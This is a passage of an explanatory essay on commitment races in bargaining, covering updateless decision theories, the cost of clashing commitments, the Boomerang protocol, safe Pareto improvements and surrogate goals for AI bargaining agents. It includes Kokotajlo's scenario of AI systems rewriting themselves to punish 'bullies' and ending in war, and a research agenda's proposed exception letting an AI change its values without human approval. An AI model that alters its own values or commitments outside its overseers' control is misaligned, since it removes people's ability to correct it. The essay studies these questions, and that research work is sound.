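A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea, sticks to its policy and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is 20 percent, Alice loses 2 on average with a policy of going straight and 1 with swerving, so she swerves. She would go straight if the probability were below 10 percent. She changes her prior only because she has thought of something new, and still doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence that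 it is crazy.

A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that going straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, it goes straight. Alice then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy according to its revised prior. When the two conflict, they prefer following the best policy.

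In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. One of the authors replied that the agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. The critic has a point about normal predictors, since Alice loses 1 by being open-minded whenever she faces one. But she can't tell whether the predictor is normal or crazy, and with a 20 percent chance that it is crazy, being open-minded leaves her 1 better off on average.

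The name "open-minded updatelessness" now covers a wider group of theories. LessWrong's topic page of that name, last edited in May 2026, applies it to attempts to let some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that such changes are necessary even for an agent that has thought of every possibility, because otherwise the agent may never act on what it learns.

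Suppose an agent's prior gives equal chances to living on Earth and living among lizards. The lizards greatly reward agents whose policy is to behave on Earth as if they updated on everything. An updateless agent may then follow that policy even after learning that it lives on Earth. A prior broad enough to learn from will probably contain many such strange possibilities.

Demski therefore considers a rule under which the agent eventually acts as if it had updated on each fact, though this may take a long time. If Ann followed this rule and insisted on $9, she would eventually stop insisting when facing an opponent committed to a high demand. This limits her losses over many encounters, but it could also help an opponent who can wait. A co-author of the 2023 essay commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that their own version changed the prior only when the agent became aware of new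 possibilities or reflected on how to set priors.

The usual objection to updating is that an agent that updates has a reason to modify itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several kinds of updateless agents keep their properties over time.

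In November 2025, Demski proposed a more definite method in *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and chooses a policy as if they were bargaining. If they can't agree, the agent updates. For each hypothesis i, let Gᵢ be how much more a policy would earn than updating would if i were true. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than updating would, the agent chooses the one that maximizes the product G₁ × G₂ × …. This prevents it from sacrificing one hypothesis completely because another has more at stake, which an ordinary updateless agent may do.

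We can apply this to Ann's choice between insisting on $9 and accepting $1. If she updates, she gives in to anyone who demands $9, so she gets $1 whichever kind of agent Bob is. Insisting gains her $8 if he is a best responder and loses her $1 if he is a committed demander. She can't raise her payoff under the first hypothesis without lowering it under the second, so the bargaining fails and she accepts $1. She does so even if she is 90 percent sure that he is a best responder. In a single negotiation, the method therefore protects Ann from a foolish commitment but makes her easy to exploit.

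Demski had noticed a similar difficulty in 2024 with the predictor who asks for $100 after a coin toss. Nothing the agent does in the outcome where it gains can benefit it in the outcome where it pays, unless the bargain between the two also covers other decisions. The newer method also has trouble when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product of the gains is at most zero, and the agent becomes indifferent between updating and policies that would improve results under the other hypotheses.

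### Thinking about bargaining but not about opponents

Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could start with a modest commitment to limit what it thinks about. Until it had found and adopted a good way to bargain, it would think about the world and about bargaining in general, but not about what particular opponents are likely to commit to.

This would help in the example with the uncertain sum. If Ann can find out whether there is $10 or $6 without thinking about Bob, she averages $7 and doesn't risk discovering his demand. She could also use the time to study fair division or learn how to make a commitment that others believe.

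Ann may not be able to think about bargaining in general without learning what Bob will do. Suppose she works out that a best responder does best to demand $9 from anyone who gives in. If she gives in to such demands and knows that Bob is a best responder, she can infer from this general fact that he will demand $9. Soto thinks agents may be able to find areas of thought that are usually safe, and that people seem to have learned a good deal of game theory without losing much bargaining power. But an agent has to decide which areas to avoid before it knows what they contain, so this decision also depends on its early beliefs.

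An agent might instead learn everything and then decide what to use. Soto objects that if this choice depends on everything the agent has learned, others can still influence the decision. If it doesn't, the agent is again following a policy it chose beforehand. An agent that knew exactly when a fact would be useful could commit to looking it up then, using it and forgetting it, but agents rarely know this in advance.

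General study also can't replace knowledge of the other side. From it, Ann can learn that insisting on $9 is worthwhile if more than a ninth of the agents she might meet are best responders, but she can't learn the actual proportion without studying those agents. Using figures for agents in general is safer than studying Bob closely, because he has little influence on them. But Bob may not be typical, and if he is equally careful not to think about Ann, their demands may clash.

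Avoiding thinking about the other agent is most useful to an agent that is still a best responder. Once Ann has adopted Yudkowsky's rule, learning that Bob demands $9 doesn't make her give in more often, so she can safely think about him. Before that, she has to decide what share is fair, and she should do so without considering what he wants the answer to be. Soto doubts that greater intelligence will make such decisions easy, because the other agents will be more intelligent too, just as getting better at the board game Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of oneself.

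## What a clash costs and how to limit it

When two agents race to commit, sometimes both do, and both end up worse off. Suppose Ann and Bob have $10 to divide, and each can either wait or commit to demanding d dollars, where d is more than 5. Neither knows the other's choice when making their own, but an agent that waits can adapt afterwards. If both wait, they get $5 each. If only one commits, that agent gets d and the other gets 10 − d. If both commit, neither gets anything.

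### The price of the race

Let p be the probability that Bob commits. Committing earns Ann (1 − p)d on average, and waiting earns her p(10 − d) + 5(1 − p). In the symmetric equilibrium the two options earn the same on average, so p = (d − 5)/5. Each agent then earns (1 − p)d = d(10 − d)/5 on average.

| Demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
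| $6 | 20% | 4% | $4.80 |
| $7 | 40% | 16% | $4.20 |
| $8 | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| $9 | 80% | 64% | $1.80 |

The last row is the game of Chicken again, with waiting in place of swerving. Compared with an even split, each agent loses (d − 5)²/5 on average, so doubling the amount each asks for above half quadruples the loss. Each agent loses 20 cents on average in a race to claim $6 and $3.20 in a race to claim $9.

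Like Chicken, the race has two equilibria in which only one agent commits, but two similar agents that can't communicate may have no way to decide which should wait.

A clash can also cost each agent a further K dollars beyond the loss of the $10. The probability of committing then falls to (d − 5)/(5 + K), and the average loss compared with an even split falls to (d − 5)²/(5 + K). Suppose Ann and Bob are racing to claim $9 and a clash costs each of them a further $15. Each commits 20 percent of the time, they clash 4 percent of the time, and each averages $4.20. They do better than when a clash costs nothing extra, because the added cost makes them commit less often.

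This works only if Ann and Bob judge each other correctly. With the $15 penalty, committing is worthwhile for Ann if she thinks Bob's chance of committing is below 20 percent. If each thinks the other has a 10 percent chance of committing, both commit and each loses $15. Agents that commit without knowing about each other can easily make this mistake, and a severe penalty then makes the result much worse.

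### When both want only a fair share

Agents can clash even if neither is trying to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other bases its definition on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

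Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but a small example shows how the two standards can conflict. Suppose A and B have $10 to divide, and B has no use for more than $5. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

The Nash solution, from 1950, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If A gets a dollars and B gets the rest, the product is a(10 − a). It is largest when a is 5, so each gets $5.

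The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is $10 for A and $5 for B. If the fraction is k, then 10k + 5k = 10, so k is two thirds. A gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33.

Each side can defend the standard that favors it. B can point out that Nash's solution would be $5 each even if B could use all $10, so the limit on what B can use shouldn't reduce its share. A can reply that an even split gives B all the money it can use, but A only half of what A can use.

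If A insists on $6.67 and B on $5, their claims add up to $11.67 and they get nothing. If each instead preferred the standard that favors the other, they would claim $5 and $3.33 and leave $1.67 unclaimed. Agents that each picked one of the two standards at random would clash only a quarter of the time. But each has a reason to find the standard that favors it more convincing. An agent in B's position that used Yudkowsky's rule would still accept A's demand about three times in four, whereas Kokotajlo's agents punish that demand every time.

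Economic theory doesn't settle which standard is right, because different ways of bargaining support different solutions. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, notes that earlier work derived the Nash solution from models in which the players take turns making offers. Dutta's own model, in which players try to commit themselves, leads to a third solution, proposed by Ehud Kalai in 1977, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion.

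### Commitments that may fail

Economists have studied clashes like these since 1982, when Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's account of bargaining into a formal model. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns their own cost of backing down, but not the other's, and decides whether to back down. If neither does, there is no deal. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when high costs of backing down are unlikely.

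Weak commitments make disagreement harder to avoid, and a variation on the $10 race helps explain why. Suppose an attempt to commit to $9 succeeds with probability q, and an agent whose attempt fails is in the same position as one that waited.

If Bob doesn't try, Ann should try, because success gets her $9 instead of $5. If Bob does try, her attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds, in which case she gains $4 if his fails and loses $1 if his succeeds too. If q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, trying is therefore worthwhile when 4(1 − q) > q, or when q is below 80 percent. Below that level, trying is better whatever the other agent does, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma, so both agents always try and they clash with probability q². If half of all attempts succeed, they clash a quarter of the time and average $3.75 each, although they would get $5 each if neither tried.

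Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found a similar pattern in 2008, in a model where players can try to commit to any share at a small cost. If attempts always succeed, there are three possible outcomes: one player gets everything, the other does, or they face a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, only one outcome remains, in which they clash with probability q². Miettinen and Perea, who built on this model, note that it lets players attempt commitments only before negotiations begin. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a 2022 survey of such models, Miettinen says the main finding is that costly and uncertain commitments may make waste unavoidable.

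A clash need not destroy the whole sum if commitments wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that last for a random length of time. Both players start with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses, then reach a deal. For example, if each commitment has a 20 percent chance of lapsing in any round, the first lapse comes after about 2.8 rounds on average. The players lose some value to the delay instead of losing the entire sum. The terms of the deal are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

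In Dutta's 2023 model, players can back down by paying a price that rises with the amount they concede. Suppose Ann and Bob are splitting $10, the price is 50 cents per dollar conceded, and Bob has asked for $5. If Ann asks for $6, Bob can accept $4 and pay 50 cents, which leaves him $3.50. If she asks for $9, he would get $1 and have to pay $2, so he would rather hold out. A very large demand can therefore strengthen the other side's commitment.

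If neither player backs down, they make new demands in the next round, and in every equilibrium Dutta studies, they eventually divide the whole sum. If the players are familiar enough with each other to drop any plan that both would rather replace, they agree immediately. Agents that have permanently rewritten their own code may have no next round, so these results don't carry over to them.

### Adding exceptions

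Ann could reduce the risk of a clash by making her commitment conditional. She might insist on $9 unless Bob has already made a conflicting commitment. In a simple game like Chicken, this amounts to promising to swerve if she turns out to be second.

However, Bob gains by leaving out this exception. Suppose an agent whose commitment includes the exception accepts $1 from an agent unconditionally committed to $9, and splits the money evenly with an agent whose commitment also includes it. Two unconditional commitments still clash. The payoffs are the same as in the original race, with a conditional commitment in place of waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent leaves out the exception 80 percent of the time and still averages only $1.80.

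The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the same objection in its 2026 research agenda. It considers two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, with a delay before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands conflict, but it might expect the other to exploit this promise and so commit unconditionally instead.

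A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought the right conditions on a commitment could solve the problem, because an agent can write exceptions for situations it doesn't yet understand. Kokotajlo replied that finding the right exceptions may take a very long time. While looking for them, a best responder may also discover that some agents will threaten it whatever it commits to. It will then add an exception for those agents, which amounts to giving in.

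Another suggestion was that agents commit to a procedure in which they first agree on the facts when they meet and then apply a bargaining solution to them. This would let them commit early without relying on early beliefs about the world. But they would still have to decide in advance which solutions to accept, so A and B could still clash. The commenter who suggested this added that an agent might remain open to the other side's good reasons for using a different procedure. Kokotajlo thought the idea was reasonable but wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, because several commitments that had once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

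An agent could also reserve the right to correct a mistake and compensate the other side. This works only if the other side is still observing the agent. If Bob stops simulating Ann after 100 steps and she realizes her mistake on step 101, he won't find out that she did.

### A delay before a commitment binds

A proposal called the Boomerang protocol keeps every commitment provisional for a fixed time. In the game of Chicken, this is like giving a driver who throws out her steering wheel one chance to catch it as it comes back.

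The protocol needs a trusted system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. Suppose the provisional period is one minute. Ann registers a demand for $9, and Bob registers the same demand a second later, before seeing hers. They have most of a minute to notice the conflict.

Before the minute is up, Ann and Bob each file a final decision, scrambled so that nobody can read it, and they reveal both after the deadline. Only Bob, who registered second, may make his decision depend on Ann's. He files "withdraw if Ann keeps her demand", and she files "keep". She gets $9 and he gets $1, whereas both would have got nothing in the ordinary race. If each is equally likely to register first, they average $5 each.

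Keeping final decisions secret until the deadline prevents a second race. If Ann could prove early that she would keep her demand, both sides would hurry to offer such proof. Anyone who learns an agent's final decision before the deadline can therefore cancel that agent's commitment, so agents have a strong reason to keep their decisions secret.

An extra rule lets the agents look for a better deal. In the proposal's example, Bob loses 20 if he swerves into a hedge, and Alice gains 10 by going straight. During the delay, Bob offers a plan in which both stop, he publicly admits that she is braver, and he pays her 1. Under this plan, he loses 1 instead of 20, and she gains 11 instead of 10. She can safely accept because the rule lets her make her withdrawal depend on his new commitment, even though it takes effect after hers.

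The protocol doesn't remove the first race, since whoever registers first still gets $9. It also can't force Bob to withdraw. He may keep his demand in the hope that Ann will be afraid to keep hers, or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also get around the secrecy by handing its decision to a reliable third party. And agents will use the system only if commitments made elsewhere are less convincing, which is the hardest condition to meet, according to the proposal.

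A more basic problem is that agents that meet only by predicting each other have no shared register. The protocol uses a clock to determine who was first, but logical time has no clock that both sides could consult.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The remedies so far try to stop the two demands from conflicting. A safe Pareto improvement instead changes how agents bargain so that, whatever demands they would have made, neither ends up worse off. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery for it, giving each the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war. Neither has to agree that the other's claim is fair.

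Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct such improvements from "token games". In these games, each player writes down a move, and a binding agreement determines what the players will actually do for each pair of moves.

The first example is a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. Without a deal, the second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better. But a deal that includes conceding would give the drivers 8 to share, while the other outcomes total at most 6.

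| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs when they settle it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver's note reads "straight" and the second's reads "swerve", the second driver actually concedes, and the first gives up 3 of the 8. If both notes read "straight", the drivers use a lottery to decide whether they really crash or both swerve.

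Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves every comparison between moves the same, so the drivers should play the game on paper as they would have played the original. They don't need to agree on how the original would have ended, because every outcome is at least as good for both drivers as the same outcome in the original.

Side payments cannot improve the $10 race in this way. To preserve the incentives, the new payoffs must be a straight-line function of the old ones, as they are in the table. Whenever at least one agent waits, the two already share the full $10, so neither can get more without the other getting less. Payoffs of $5 and $9 must therefore stay the same. A straight line that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so a clash must still pay nothing.

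Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. Ann and Bob first sell the outsider a certificate, then each writes "commit" or "wait" on paper. They collect the $10 whatever they write. If both write "commit", they give all of it to the certificate's holder. Otherwise, they divide it as the race would have done. A buyer who expects a clash 64 percent of the time would pay up to $6.40 for the certificate. Ann and Bob share this price, so each gets $3.20 whatever they write, plus an average of $1.80 from the game, for a total of $5, the same as an even split.

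This works only if the agents make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must also have no influence over how the agents play, and the agents must learn nothing from the price, so a third party may have to hold the money until afterwards. The first condition is hard to satisfy in a commitment race, because one of the agents may already have committed when they meet.

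Agents must also choose among the possible improvements, and may disagree about which one to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has its usual way of bargaining. If this would produce a wasteful result and both programs are willing to renegotiate, each announces a set of better outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. If not, they keep the original result.

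DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least far enough that both get the least they could receive in any efficient outcome. In the race to claim $9, this minimum is $1, which an agent gets when it waits and the other commits. Offering Bob $1 after a clash seems safe for Ann, because he could have had that much by yielding. But if agents could also claim the full $10, the guaranteed minimum would be $0.

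The main objection to making clashes less harmful is that it may encourage larger demands. Suppose Ann and Bob both know that a clash will pay them $1 each. If the other agent has committed, committing and waiting now both pay $1, and if the other waits, committing pays $9 instead of $5. Both therefore have good reason to commit, and they end up with $1 each, less than the $1.80 they averaged in the original race. The change would have made them better off if they had kept their old strategies.

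An agent may refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement if taking part would lead the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda treats this as an open problem and considers two possible requirements. An agent's demands might have to be independent of whether the other side takes part, and perhaps also of whether the agent expects it to.

### Giving the other side something harmless to threaten

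A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for an agent that faces threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose Bob sends an AI system to bargain for him, and Ann might threaten to burn down his warehouse. Bob builds the system to treat a threat to delete a worthless file exactly like a threat against the warehouse. Ann can now get the same concessions by threatening the file, and she has reason to prefer this because deleting a file is easier and safer than arson. If the system refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses only the file.

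*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines how to build this behavior into systems based on language models. Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side, and Bob doesn't need to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But Ann must believe that Bob's system cares about the file. If she ignores the file and threatens the warehouse, Bob gets no benefit, and any change to how his system responds to such threats could hurt him.

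The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. If Bob's system adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how much to demand, it treats losing the file as a real loss and makes its demands with that in mind. But if Bob sets the demands first, knowing that Ann will threaten only a worthless file, he has little reason to be careful.

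Much of the agenda concerns decisions that could rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change. The agenda proposes an exception for such cases. It also includes plans to test when current models recommend actions that would rule out these improvements.

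A reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni replied that they probably would, but that they or the people in charge of them might first make a mistake they couldn't undo. That is reasonable, but it implies that safe Pareto improvements also have a deadline.

### Making the damage grow with the conflict

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed replacing the all-or-nothing clash with gradual punishment. Each agent commits to a share before looking at the other's commitment. If the two demands overlap, each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it left for the other, plus another 50 cents of the other's money for every dollar its own share falls short of its demand.

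Suppose Ann and Bob each demand $5.10 of $10, leaving $4.90 for the other. Each is cut to $4.90, which is 20 cents short of their demand, so each destroys another 10 cents of the other's share. That increases the shortfall and leads to more punishment, until both have $4.70. In an ordinary demand game, the same 20-cent overlap would leave both with nothing.

The second punishment is necessary because the first doesn't deter greed. If Bob only cut Ann back to $4.90, she could ask for $7 at no risk, since she would get $7 if he asked for only $3 and $4.90 otherwise. With the second punishment, if Bob asks for $5, each dollar Ann demands above $5 costs her a dollar. The proposal also includes a backup rule for dividing any money that neither side has claimed.

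Gradual punishment would help A and B, who disagreed about the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. If A demands $6.67 and B demands $5, they get $3.33 and $1.67, so together they keep half of the $10. It helps much less when both agents are aggressive. If both demand x dollars, where x is at least 5, each gets 20 − 3x dollars, or nothing if this is negative. Each therefore gets $2 if both demand $6, and nothing if both demand $6.67 or more.

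The author's original argument relied on agents not looking at each other until they had committed. The author dropped it after finding the exception that can make blind commitment advantageous. Another participant argued that refusing an inflexible agent still punishes its earlier decision to become inflexible. The author thought this might be a better reason to expect fair outcomes, but was no longer certain that outcomes would be fair. The revised essay makes the more modest claim that the method can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.
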